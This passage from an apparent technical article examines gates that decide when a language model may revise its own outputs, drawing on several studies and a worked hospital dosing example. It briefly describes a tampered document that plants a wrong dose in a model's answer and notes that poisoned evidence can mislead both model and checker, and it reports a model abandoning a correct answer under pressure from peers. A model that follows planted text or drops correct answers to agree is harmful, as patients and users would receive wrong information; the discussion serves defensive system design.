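In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers chose the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. A gate would have had to classify the first answer as correct to block that revision.

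Hu calls a model's ability to judge its own answers "self-knowledge". Across six model families, its AUROC over all questions ranged from 0.64 for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA to 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC. Hu also reports AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.86 for separating harmful from beneficial revisions among only the answers that the four main models changed.

A gate tuned to catch about 95% of harmful revisions did so, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones and did no better than a simple confidence cutoff. Blocking this many beneficial revisions is likely with AUROCs in this range. If the scores of harmful and beneficial revisions follow bell curves of equal width, a gate using a score with an AUROC of 0.72, about the average in the study, has to block 79% of beneficial revisions to catch 95% of harmful ones. At an AUROC of 0.89, it still has to block 46%.

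More elaborate signals didn't remove the limit:

- A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83.
- Combining three confidence signals gave an average AUROC 0.05 lower than using the best one alone.
- A classifier trained on the model's written reasons for revising scored 0.46, about the same as chance.
- Repeated sampling reached 0.71 at best. In a test on Qwen2.5-14B, raising the number of samples from 6 to 24 increased the AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.57.

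Larger models had the same problem. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Hu also altered models' activations to raise or lower their confidence in their first answers. At moderate strengths, this changed how often the models revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that two tasks are equally hard, but it doesn't show that either is very hard. The evidence that they are hard comes from Hu's measurements, which cover only open models. A better score might also exist for the same signals.

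Most importantly, the measured limit doesn't apply to a checker that brings new information. The equation still holds, but the AUROC on both sides can be much higher. The hospital's model may be unable to determine whether 100 mg is right, while a checker with a trusted leaflet can look it up. Hu accepts this and recommends adding a verifier, retrieved evidence or another independent way to reach the answer.

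Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found that most of the value of their fine-tuned gate, which decides whether to revise each draft, came from the retrieved evidence. On 25,870 test questions, revising every draft corrected 9.3 to 13.4% of the drafts and spoiled 3.1 to 3.3%, depending on the retrieval method. The gate gained a further 1.10 to 1.33 points of accuracy by leaving some drafts unchanged. That gain fell to between 0.18 and 0.25 points when they retrained the gate with the passages hidden or with passages retrieved for a different question.

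Even with evidence, the gate let through 38 to 46% of the harmful revisions. Evidence can also mislead the editor. In one case, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife and the retrieved passage agreed, but the editor changed the answer to Anne of Cleves, whose name appeared in the same passage.

The proof also depends on each question having only one right option. In free text, an editor can reword a right answer harmlessly, and a gate could allow the edit because the meaning hasn't changed, without any information about whether the answer is correct. Hu's definition also counts a switch from one wrong option to another as beneficial, so a score that perfectly separated the two groups would still allow failed repairs, and it would estimate p well but provide no information about r.

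An imperfect score can still be worth using, as Zhang's exploratory result for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ suggests. The benefit depends on both the score's AUROC and the mix of harmful and helpful revisions. In one of Hu's samples, 333 of 452 revisions were harmful, so blocking every revision would have been better than allowing every one.

Filtering may be easier with reasons than with votes alone. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* tested a prompt called an evidence gate on models that had received an expert's argument. With Claude Sonnet 4, the prompt cut switches to a wrong answer by 6.3 percentage points, while switches to a right answer rose from 54.7% to 56.6%. But the effect varied between models, and in a control comparison of seven models, the reduction in switches to a wrong answer was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.

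Adding more checkers with the same blind spots is less promising. Hu also let groups of models revise their answers over several rounds, with no gate. Groups that began mostly wrong tended to settle on a wrong answer, and increasing their size from 6 to 24 members didn't help. When a minority began with the right answer, the majority outvoted it in 71 to 100% of cases, though the samples were small. The groups were answering questions rather than judging edits, but checkers that share a misconception could agree on a false correction in the same way.

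### When the editor is confident and wrong

Hu's gate acted on finished revisions, whereas Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, tested whether confidence could guide an editor while it wrote. They studied automatic post-editing, in which a model corrects a machine translation. Their data were professional corrections of translations from English into Sinhala, Marathi and Tamil.

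At each step, a penalty λ made the editor less likely to write any token that didn't appear nearby in the original translation. The method multiplied the relative probability of such a token by e^(−λ). At λ = 0 the editor could change anything, and at high values it copied the translation. The penalty works somewhat like an edit threshold, because a higher value requires a stronger preference for the change.

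The researchers compared a fixed penalty with three that varied with the editor's confidence. One weakened when the editor's confidence in its next token was high, another when the editor gave copying a low probability, and the third when its confidence had been high throughout the text so far. If confident edits were usually good, these three penalties should have outperformed the fixed one.

The table gives the translation edit rate (TER) for one editor, Gemma 3 1B. TER is roughly the number of changes per 100 words needed to match the human version, so lower is better.

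| Method | Sinhala, literary text | Sinhala, low-quality translations | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 24.98 | 59.19 | 22.93 |
| Editing without a penalty | 25.85 | 56.89 | 22.24 |
| Penalty adjusted for certainty about the next token | 25.72 | 56.99 | 22.06 |
| Penalty adjusted for the probability of copying | 25.37 | 56.58 | 21.83 |
| Penalty adjusted for confidence in the text so far | 25.32 | Not reported | Not reported |
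| Fixed penalty | 24.98 | 55.21 | 21.73 |

On literary text, the fixed penalty beat every confidence-adjusted one, but its best setting only matched the score of the unedited translation. The editor's changes made the text worse on average, so the best policy was to suppress them. The fixed penalty also scored highest on the low-quality translations and on Marathi, improving on the unedited text by 3.98 and 1.20 points respectively.

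The case against confidence is weaker on BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with the human version (higher is better). The penalty adjusted for the probability of copying slightly outperformed the fixed one on literary text (67.45 against 67.38) and on Marathi (69.96 against 69.72). The results are stronger evidence that confidence added little than that it did harm.

It added little because the editor's token probabilities were, on average, nearly the same for right and wrong decisions, so a threshold on them would barely have separated the two. On literary text, the editor's mean probability for the new token was 0.81 when it made the same change as the human and 0.80 when it changed a token that the human had left alone. For copied tokens, the mean was 0.95 whether the editor was right or wrong to copy them.

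Separate checkers also did poorly when they had only the English sentence and its translation. The editor had both too, so adding a second model does not necessarily add information. Wijesiri and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which of 200 literary translations needed editing, and it chose 192. It caught 144 of the 146 that the human had changed but also flagged 48 of the other 54, a false edit rate of 89%. A model fine-tuned to estimate translation quality reached an AUROC of 0.745, while two ready-made tools scored 0.58 and 0.45.

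The human corrections may be part of the problem. The professionals were free to change style, and about half of their edits in a sample of the literary text were stylistic changes or complete rewrites. No score can reliably predict arbitrary preferences. The researchers suspect that these inconsistent corrections caused both the bad edits and the uninformative confidence, but they haven't proved it.

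Confidence may work better where errors are clearer, as in speech transcripts. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), a language model used confidence scores to select what to correct. On high-confidence utterances, harmful corrections ranged from 1.1% to 5.0% across three datasets.

### Turning a score into a probability

A score that ranks outputs well can still lead to bad decisions if the designer treats it as a probability, because raw scores may not be calibrated. If a score is calibrated, 90% of the outputs that score 0.9 are bad, as are 20% of those that score 0.2. AUROC doesn't reveal poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, halving every score turns 0.9 into 0.45 but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

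Suppose the hospital has experts label 1,000 answers, of which 100 turn out to be bad. With M equal to F and the clumsy editor (r = 0.8, h = 0.5), the threshold is again 0.38. In this constructed example, the checker overstates the chance of error:

| Raw score | Answers | Bad answers | Share that are bad | Repaired if edited | Spoiled if edited | Net gain from editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
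| 0.1 | 600 | 10 | 2% | 8 | 295 | −287F |
| 0.3 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 8 | 95 | −87F |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 16 | 40 | −24F |
| 0.7 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 24 | 15 | +9F |
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 24 | 5 | +19F |

If the hospital applies the threshold to the raw scores, the gate edits every answer that scores 0.5 or more. It repairs 64 answers and spoils 60, for a net gain of only 4F. The gain is small because the rule edits the answers that score 0.5 as if half of them were bad, when only a fifth are.

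Recalibration replaces each raw score with the share of bad outputs among labelled cases with that score. Here, 0.5 becomes 0.20, 0.7 becomes 0.50 and 0.9 becomes 0.75. With the same checker, editor, costs and threshold of 0.38, the gate now edits only the answers with raw scores of 0.7 and 0.9. It repairs 48 answers and spoils 20, for a net gain of 28F, seven times the previous gain.

Real scores rarely fall into five neat groups, so designers usually fit a curve to the labelled cases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Temperature scaling, which is common for language models, divides the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

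Recalibration of this kind can correct the scale of a score but can't add information. If useful and useless edits both score about 0.8, it will shift both scores by about the same amount. Wijesiri and colleagues tried temperature scaling on their editor, and the fixed penalty still performed best. Free editing became worse, with TER rising from 25.84 to 27.63, presumably because the new temperature changed the editor's text as well as its confidence.

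A designer can also skip recalibration and choose the raw threshold that works best on labelled cases, as Kashani Motlagh and colleagues did. This is simpler if M and F are fixed. If either changes, the designer has to search for a new threshold, whereas with a calibrated score they would only need to recalculate p*.

### Checks before trusting a score

The designer should measure AUROC on the edits the system proposes, because those are the only outputs the gate applies to. A score may work well across all outputs but poorly on that subset. In Hu's tests of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, AUROC was 0.66 on all first answers but 0.57 on the answers the model revised. The sample also has to be large enough. For gemma-2-9B on ARC, AUROC appeared to rise from 0.72 to 0.86, but the model had revised only 35 answers, so the difference could have been chance.

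To run this check, the designer can apply the real editor to a sample of outputs and have people label both the original and the proposed replacement. Labelling both versions separates successful repairs from failed ones, and harmful false corrections from harmless rewrites. The designer can also use these labels for recalibration.

The designer should also check whether the score uses information that the first model lacked. One way is to hide the evidence from the checker, or swap in evidence from an unrelated case, and measure AUROC again. If AUROC barely changes, the score doesn't depend much on the evidence and may add little to the model's own confidence, despite the extra computation. Evidence that the first model has already read doesn't count as new information, because an error planted there can mislead both the model and the checker.

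## Limiting what an edit may change

Even with a good score, a gate makes some wrong decisions, and the damage from each depends partly on how much text the decision covers. A designer can limit that damage by applying the gate to smaller pieces of text or by making the original harder to replace.

### Answers, claims and spans

A gate can apply its threshold to a whole answer, a single claim or a *span* (a short run of changed text). FACTCORRECTOR's final check accepts or rejects a whole rewritten answer, while Microsoft's system works sentence by sentence. A gate that works on spans can keep a good edit and reject the unwanted changes that came with it.

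Suppose a tampered document leads the hospital's model to write "Take 100 mg once a day, swallow it whole and avoid grapefruit." Only the dose differs from the leaflet. The editor rewrites the sentence as "Take 10 mg once daily, swallow it whole and avoid alcohol." Software compares the two versions word by word and finds three changes. The checker estimates the probability that each change improves the text, and the edit threshold is 0.50.

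| Proposed edit | Effect | Score | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100" becomes "10" | Repairs the planted dose | 0.96 | Allows the edit |
| "a day" becomes "daily" | Rewords a correct phrase | 0.41 | Restores the original |
| "grapefruit" becomes "alcohol" | Removes a correct warning | 0.08 | Restores the original |

The patient reads the correct instruction, "Take 10 mg once a day, swallow it whole and avoid grapefruit". If the gate could only accept or reject changes to the whole sentence, the patient would have read either a tenfold overdose or an instruction with a missing warning.

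Smaller units carry their own risk, because some edits are only correct together. Suppose the original is "Take two tablets of 5 mg" and the rewrite changes it to "Take one tablet of 10 mg". Both give the correct dose, but a gate that accepts only the first change produces "one tablet of 5 mg", which is half the dose, and one that accepts only the second produces double the dose. A designer can group such edits so the gate treats them as one, or have the checker read the assembled sentence before it reaches the patient.

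### Rewriting first and vetoing afterwards

Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, tested a span-level gate called EditVeto on historical newspapers and books. Optical character recognition (OCR) software had turned the scanned pages into text and misread some characters. Language models can repair many of these errors, but they also modernise old spellings and change words that were already right. EditVeto works in five steps:

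1. A language model, acting as the editor, rewrites a whole passage, such as a paragraph or a page.
2. Software aligns the rewrite with the OCR text, using the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.
3. The software groups adjacent changes into blocks. Matching text separates one block from the next.
4. A small language model, acting as the checker, reads each block with 60 characters of context on either side and estimates the probability that the change helps.
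5. If the probability is at or above the threshold, the gate keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the OCR text.

Every character of the result therefore comes from either the original or the rewrite, and if the gate refuses every block, the original comes back intact. This also puts a ceiling on the damage. If the result differs from the original by d character changes, then

errors in the result ≤ errors in the original + d

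A gate that allows up to 12 character changes can introduce at most 12 character errors. It doesn't limit how serious those errors are, since adding one character turns 10 mg into 100 mg.

The study used two measures. The first, the character match error rate (cMER), compares the output with a transcription that people have verified:

cMER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

H is the number of matching characters, and S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the alignment. With 980 matches and 24 errors, cMER is 24/1,004, or about 0.024, close to the 0.0226 of the uncorrected test texts. The scoring ignores case and punctuation.

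The second measure, the preference score, counts passages instead of characters. Each passage scores +1 if correction lowered its error rate, −1 if correction raised it and 0 if the rate stayed the same, and the preference score is the average. A system can lower its overall cMER by repairing a few very noisy pages while damaging many clean ones, and the preference score shows that damage. On 30 nearly clean pages of German books, Qwen3-32B's rewrites scored −0.97 without a gate, meaning 29 pages got worse and none improved. With the gate, the score on those pages was 0.30.

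### Where the threshold of one half came from

To train the checker, Fonseca Cacho applied each block on its own to the original text and measured the change in cMER. Blocks that lowered cMER counted as helpful, and blocks that raised it counted as harmful. The checker learned this distinction from rewrites by two Qwen3 models.

Fonseca Cacho then chose the threshold using about 30,000 labelled blocks that the checker had not trained on. The score for each candidate threshold was the total reduction in cMER across the blocks the gate would keep, minus the total increase, and the highest score determined the choice. Under this rule, lowering the threshold to include another group of edits is worthwhile as long as the group removes more error than it adds. The chosen threshold was 0.5065, or 0.4990 for a version of the checker that ignored the editor's token probabilities.

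A value near one half fits the rule that weighs predicted repair against predicted harm. The score here is the probability that an edit helps, so the break-even score is 0.5 when a typical helpful edit gains as much as a typical harmful one loses. Counting character errors makes the gain and loss equal, because spoiling a right character counts as much as fixing a wrong one. A designer who wants a spoiled output to count three times as much as a repaired one can multiply the losses by three before adding them up, and the same search will then return the same threshold or a higher one.

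The version without token probabilities did almost as well as the full one, matching its test cMER to four decimal places for four of the five editors. Thresholds on token probabilities alone were weak, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63 on blocks held out from training, against about 0.95 for the trained checker. On the test texts, the trained checker's AUROC was lower, at 0.87 to 0.91, but still high compared with most of the figures Hu reported for models judging their own revisions. That may be because OCR errors are easier to judge, since a misread word often looks wrong in its context. A planted error such as "100 mg" is good English, so a checker that uses only the surrounding sentence might score its repair much less reliably.

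### Knowing where the error is

Finding the errors first and asking the editor to replace only those can leave the text worse than no correction, even when the error locations are correct. Fonseca Cacho marked the true error locations for Qwen3-8B and asked it for one replacement at a time. The resulting cMER was 0.0562, against 0.0275 for the untouched text.

The editor had 13,167 marked spans to fix. The software rejected 5,229 of its proposals as too long or wrongly formatted, and the editor returned another 4,677 spans unchanged. Of the 3,261 proposals that changed the text, only 331 matched the verified transcription. The editor often returned the original span with a piece of the following text attached, which duplicated that text in the passage.

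When the same model rewrote whole passages and the gate kept only the blocks that touched a true error, cMER was 0.0229, compared with 0.0247 for the unfiltered rewrites, and the preference score rose from 0.42 to 0.65. For this editor, allowing free rewriting and rejecting the unwanted changes worked better than confining it to the faulty parts. The study tested the confined approach with only one model and one prompt, so the result doesn't show that the approach always fails. Microsoft's system, for instance, rewrites whole sentences, which give the editor much more text to work from than a few damaged characters.

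Judging the edits was more useful than knowing where the errors were. For all five editors on the development texts, EditVeto's trained gate achieved a lower cMER than the gate given the true error locations. The latter gate accepted any change that touched an error, including changes that replaced one error with another. In terms of the cost calculation, it had perfect information about p but none about r.

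### What the gate achieved

The main test used a frozen checker and threshold on 590 passages in English, French and German. The checker had not been trained on rewrites from two of the editors, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-72B. Another editor was a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the correction task.

| Editor | cMER without gate | cMER with gate | Preference without gate | Preference with gate |
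|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0184 | 0.0153 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0146 | 0.0119 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.0140 | 0.0114 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0158 | 0.0116 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0149 | 0.0106 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

All ten improvements were statistically significant. They were roughly 50 to 62% of the reduction in cMER possible for a gate that chose among the same edits with access to the verified text. But the gate raised cMER for four of the five editors on French newspapers from one collection, the only official category without development texts.

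Mistral-Small-24B gained the most from the gate, although it had been one of the less promising editors without it. On the development texts, it changed too much, and its ungated rewrites had a cMER of 0.0251, slightly worse than Qwen3-8B's. But it proposed about twice as many helpful blocks as Qwen3-8B, and the gate lowered its cMER to 0.0133, among the best. A designer who plans to use a span-level gate should therefore compare editors with the gate in place. An editor that proposes many good changes along with many bad ones may be a better choice than one that proposes few changes, because a gate can remove bad edits but can't supply missing ones.

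### When caution spoils a good editor

Fonseca Cacho also applied the gate to the published entries in a 2026 competition on the same texts. It lowered cMER for every run by three of the four teams, but raised it from 0.0050 to 0.0065 for the winning run. The winner had trained a 24-billion-parameter model further on about 80 billion tokens before fine-tuning it for the task, and its edits were much more accurate than those of the models EditVeto's checker had learned from. Fonseca Cacho's explanation is that when most of a system's edits are right, most of the vetoed ones are right too. The study doesn't report how many of the winner's edits were vetoed.

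Suppose a gate blocks 80% of harmful edits and 10% of helpful ones, and that each helpful edit adds one point while each harmful edit subtracts one. An editor proposes 60 helpful edits and 40 harmful ones. Without the gate, the net gain is 60 − 40 = 20 points. With it, 54 helpful edits and 8 harmful ones get through, for a net gain of 46. Now suppose a better editor proposes 95 helpful edits and 5 harmful ones. The net gain is 90 without the gate and 84.5 with it, because the gate blocks 4 harmful edits and 9.5 helpful ones.

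In general, if q is the share of the editor's edits that help, b the share of harmful edits that the gate blocks and v the share of helpful edits that it vetoes, the gate is worth having only when (1 − q)b is greater than qv. That means

q < b / (b + v)

The limit for this gate is 80/90, or about 89%. The base-rate problem applies here too, because when bad edits are rare, a gate that mistakenly vetoes even a small share of good edits blocks more repairs than errors.

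The meaning of a score also depends on the editor. Suppose half of the edits in the checker's training data were helpful, and the checker gives a new edit a score of 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3. The evidence in the text then counts slightly against the edit. If the editor is right 95% of the time, the odds before looking at the text are 19 to 1, and the same evidence lowers them only to about 13 to 1. The edit has a 93% chance of helping, but a gate with a threshold of 0.50 will reject it because its score is 0.40.

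Later results fit this account. When Fonseca Cacho retrained the checker on rewrites from six editors, two of them fine-tuned, the best threshold fell from 0.51 to 0.38. The retrained gate lowered cMER by 0.0043 for Qwen2.5-72B without fine-tuning, but by only 0.0011 to 0.0021 for four fine-tuned editors. For a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, the most accurate single editor in the study, the gate made no significant difference (cMER was 0.0072 without it and 0.0071 with it). These runs are weaker evidence than the main test because they reused its passages after the first results were known.

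Adding the gate to the winning entry raised its preference score but worsened its cMER. Most of the gain in preference came from the nearly clean German pages, where the gate blocked edits to text that needed almost none. An archive that wants the fewest errors overall should leave the gate out, but one that wants to minimize the number of pages made worse by correction might still use it.

Fonseca Cacho suggests adapting the gate to each editor's accuracy. One attempt varied the threshold by language, by how much the editor changed or by an estimate of the editor's confidence, but did no better than a single threshold on held-out data. Until a better method exists, the practical safeguard is to compare the editor's results with and without the gate, and repeat the comparison whenever the editor improves.

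### Favouring the original

Designers of grammar correction software dealt with excessive editing before large language models became the usual tool for the task. *GECToR* (2020) gives each word a tag, such as "keep", "delete" or "replace with *a*", and then applies the tags instead of writing a new sentence. One part of the model estimates whether each word is an error, and another predicts the tag.

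GECToR has two settings that favour the original text. The *confidence bias* is a bonus added to the probability of the "keep" tag for each word. Suppose that for the word "start", the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "keep" and 0.50 to changing it to "starts". Without a bonus, the software makes the change. A bonus of 0.10 raises "keep" to 0.55, so the word stays. The *minimum error probability* applies to the whole sentence. The software leaves a sentence unchanged unless the model's estimated probability that it contains an error reaches this threshold.

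The best values differed between versions of the model:

| Version of GECToR | Bonus for keeping a word | Minimum error probability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| XLNet | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| All three combined | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The XLNet version used more than three times the bonus of the BERT version for the same task, so a designer who swaps one editor for another can't simply reuse the old settings.

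*Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) explains that GECToR passes a sentence through the model up to four times because some corrections depend on others. This helps with linked edits, such as those in the "two tablets of 5 mg" example, but each pass is also another chance to make a false correction.

The tagger edits more conservatively than newer models. When Goto and colleagues ran a small version of it on CWEB-G, a set of web text with few errors, 45.6% of its edits matched the human corrections, and it made 28.9% of the edits that were needed. In a single ordinary run, 36.0% of Qwen3-8B's edits matched, and it made 53.5% of the needed edits. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the two settings.

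An agreement check is another way to favour the original. The software turns a claim into a question, such as "What is the adult dose?", and compares the draft's answer with the answer in the evidence. It calls the editor only if the two conflict. If the draft says "Take it with food" and the hospital's leaflet doesn't mention food, there is no conflict, so the editor isn't called. The check doesn't limit what the editor changes once it is called, so a separate safeguard has to protect the words around the claim.

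### Requiring several versions to agree

The voting method that Goto and colleagues tested is also a span-level gate, because it counts votes for each edit separately. The final sentence may therefore differ from the outputs of all eight runs.

In one example, a learner had written "when the semester start". A single run of Llama-3.1-8B corrected this to "starts", but it also changed "travelling" to the American spelling, made other needless changes and added irrelevant text at the end. Requiring two of eight versions to agree removed the irrelevant text. Requiring seven to agree left only the change to "starts", but the human corrector had made one other change, which this output lacked.

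Goto and colleagues found that voting on individual edits worked better than minimum Bayes risk decoding, which also generates eight versions but returns the whole version that agrees best with the rest. They scored both with F0.5, which combines precision with the share of needed edits made and gives precision more weight. On CWEB-G, Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.9 in a single run, 22.8 with minimum Bayes risk decoding and 36.9 with voting on edits. Voting can remove unwanted changes that differ between versions, even when every version contains one and picking any whole version would keep it.

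Voting helped most where the text needed few corrections. It raised F0.5 for all three models on Ukrainian text, which needed about one word changed per sentence. It lowered F0.5 for all three on German text, which needed almost three, and Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.5 to 48.7. Czech was an exception, as the text had many errors but scores still improved after voting.

Voting also did little for a version of Llama 2 already fine-tuned to make only necessary corrections. It scored 43.6 on CWEB-G without voting and 43.4 with it, though voting added 1.3 points on BEA-2019, a collection with more errors. EditVeto had a similar but stronger effect on the competition winner.

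A gate can also combine agreement with a score. In a later experiment, Fonseca Cacho pooled the edits of four fine-tuned editors and let the threshold depend on how many had proposed the same change. An edit needed a score of 0.779 if one editor proposed it, 0.310 if two did, and only 0.012 if three or four did, so the gate would accept almost anything that three editors agreed on. The pooled system reached a cMER of 0.0069, compared with 0.0085 for the best single editor on development data with its gate. The study didn't separate the effect of the falling thresholds from that of pooling the edits.

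Such low thresholds are safe only if the editors tend to make different mistakes. Two of the four shared a base model and most of their training data, and Fonseca Cacho acknowledges that counting them as two was a choice. Adding repeated samples from two of the editors made the results worse in every combination tried. In the hospital case, four editors that read the same poisoned leaflet would agree on 100 mg, and a threshold of 0.012 would allow it.

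### Undoing an edit afterwards

The restraints so far depend on an edit's own score or the votes for it. A system can also apply the edit provisionally, score the whole new version, and restore the earlier one if the new one looks worse. This is called *rollback*, and the system must keep the earlier version to do it.

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, tested rollback on reasoning problems. Their checker gives each answer an error score between 0 and 1, made up of three parts:

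- disagreement among five independently sampled solutions, with a weight of 0.40
- the model's lowest stated confidence in any step, converted to a measure of doubt, with a weight of 0.35
- any step that doesn't follow from the one before, with a weight of 0.25

If a revision raises the error score by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version. If a revision brings back an answer dropped one round earlier, the system stops and uses the version with the lowest error score. It makes at most three revisions.

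The score also controls how much the editor may change. Above 0.7, the system instructs the editor to regenerate everything from the faulty step onward. At or below 0.7, it instructs the editor to make only a minimal edit and preserve the rest.

With GPT-4 as the model, the full system answered 79.8% of 440 problems correctly, compared with 77.1% without rollback, a difference of about 12 problems. Wu and colleagues also report that rollback cut "overshoot", or harmful revision, from 15.6% of problems to 8.2%. But they count overshoot when the system's own error score rises, not when a right answer is lost. Because rollback acts on that same score, the drop in overshoot is weak evidence of how many right answers rollback saved. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of its benefit, but that gain is modest.

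Rollback fails when the checker scores the bad version better. If a revision makes all five sampled solutions agree on the same wrong answer, the error score falls and the system keeps the revision. Confidence and agreement are as weak a basis for deciding whether to undo an edit as for deciding whether to make one, so the hospital's rollback check should use the trusted leaflet instead.

CyberCorrect's rule keeps a revision even if it scores slightly worse than the original. This margin allows for noise in the score. If one more of the five solutions disagrees with the majority, the error score rises by 0.08, which alone would trigger a rollback if there were no margin. FACTCORRECTOR uses a more conservative rule and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better than the original.

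An even stricter rule requires the new version to meet a fixed standard, whatever the original scored. Systems that rewrite text to remove insults or contradictions can work this way, accepting a candidate only when the checker gives it, say, a 95% probability of satisfying the constraint. Raising the standard generally makes more outputs comply but makes the text less fluent, because the most natural wording may fall just short and the system must use a more awkward one. A hospital would accept clumsy sentences in return for correct doses, but a company polishing its marketing copy might not.

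## Fitting the threshold on data and keeping it valid in use

A designer who caps the false edit rate doesn't have to decide how bad each of the two errors is. The threshold is also easy to find, because the designer can read it off the scores of outputs known to be good. The scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities.

### The fitting procedure

Suppose the hospital wants its gate to overwrite at most 0.1% of good answers. Pharmacists have confirmed that 6,000 of the assistant's answers are right and that another 100 are wrong. The hospital then works through these steps:

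1. Split the good answers at random into two sets of 3,000 and put one set away.
2. Run the checker on the other set and sort the scores.
3. Set the threshold at the quantile that matches the cap. Since 0.1% of 3,000 is three, the threshold goes between the third-highest score and the fourth.
4. Run the gate on the 100 wrong answers and count how many it acts on.
5. Freeze the threshold, along with the checker, the editor and their prompts.
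6. Run the frozen gate once on the good answers that were put away, and report that result.

In this constructed example, the highest scores among the first 3,000 good answers are 0.992, 0.985, 0.978, 0.969 and 0.961. A threshold of 0.97 allows three false edits, so the hospital picks that. The gate then acts on 40 of the 100 wrong answers, which is a poor detection rate. Lowering the threshold would break the cap, so to improve it the hospital has to find a better score or accept more false edits.

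The hospital chose 0.97 to produce exactly three false edits in the first set, so that count is not evidence that the gate meets its cap. The second set gives an unbiased estimate, but only the first time it is used. If the hospital adjusts the threshold because of the result, those answers become fitting data, and it needs new answers to test the new threshold.

Labels need more care here than in most evaluations. With a cap of three in 3,000, three wrong answers that the pharmacists mistook for right ones could use up the whole allowance, because a good checker will give them high scores, and the threshold would then be set far too high. It's worth having a second person read the highest-scoring "good" answers without seeing the scores. For the same reason, ordinary traffic is a bad substitute for confirmed good outputs. If 0.5% of it is bad, the top 0.1% of scores may belong mostly to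 bad outputs.

### How many outputs the test needs

If the true false edit rate is p, the chance of seeing no false edits in n independent good outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

So if the gate makes no false edits in n good outputs, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. A claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 good outputs, and 300 clean results support a claim of only 1%. Each false edit in the test raises the number needed:

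| False edits in the test | Good outputs needed to claim 1% | Good outputs needed to claim 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

A gate can meet its cap and still fail this test. If the hospital's gate has a true rate of 0.05%, half the cap, it has only a 22% chance of making no false edits in 3,000 answers. With 30,000 answers, the test allows up to 20 false edits, and the same gate passes about 92% of the time. A designer who can't run a test of that size has to choose a stricter threshold than the cap alone would require, or make a weaker claim.

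The outputs also have to be independent. A sample of 3,000 answers to the same 100 questions contains much less information than 3,000 answers to different questions, because a checker that misjudges one answer will probably misjudge its near copies too. When questions repeat, it is safer to count questions instead of answers.

Measuring the detection rate takes fewer cases, because the designer rarely needs to know it to within a tenth of a percentage point. Even so, catching 40 of 100 wrong answers is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 31% to 50%. Catching 400 of 1,000 narrows the range to between 37% and 43%.

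### Thresholds with a guarantee

Two statistical methods build the uncertainty into the choice of threshold, so the designer doesn't have to guess at a safety margin.

*Conformal risk control* limits the average rate of errors. For a cap α on false edits, it picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of good outputs in the fitting data, also called the calibration set, and k is the number of them that the gate would edit. The extra 1 stands for the next good output, which nobody has seen yet. If that output resembles the others, it's equally likely to land at any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance that it lands among the top k + 1 is (k + 1) / (n + 1). With 3,000 answers and a cap of 0.1%, k can be at most 2, not 3. The hospital's threshold moves from 0.97 to about 0.98.

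The same method works when some harms are worse than others. A designer might count a spoiled dose as 1 and a harmless rewording as 0.1, and cap the average harm. The harm on each output must have a known maximum, and it must never increase as the threshold rises.

This guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of calibration set, so an unlucky set could still give the hospital a threshold that breaks the cap for as long as the gate is in use. *Learn-then-Test* limits that risk by testing each candidate threshold. It calculates how likely it would be to see so few false edits if the true rate were exactly at the cap, and the threshold passes if that probability is 5% or less. The designer fixes the list of candidates in advance, tests them from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of choosing a threshold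 that breaks the cap at 5% or less, however many candidates there are.

On the hospital's data, Learn-then-Test is much stricter. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false edits in 3,000 answers would be just under 5%, so a threshold that makes no false edits passes. The chance of one or none would be about 20%, so a threshold that makes even one fails. The threshold therefore has to be above 0.992, the highest score of any good answer. More data narrows the gap between the methods. With 10,000 good answers, conformal risk control allows nine false edits and Learn-then-Test allows four.

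Learn-then-Test can also handle measures that rise and fall as the threshold moves, such as the harm from spoiled answers minus the benefit from repaired ones. Its guarantee is the more useful of the two for a hospital choosing one threshold for one assistant, because the hospital will rely on a single calibration set rather than an average over many.

Both methods assume that future good outputs resemble the calibration set, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. New topics, a new model, or a deliberate attack can break that assumption. Even a guaranteed cap on false edits doesn't ensure that the gate catches any bad outputs.

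### Choosing a threshold by vote

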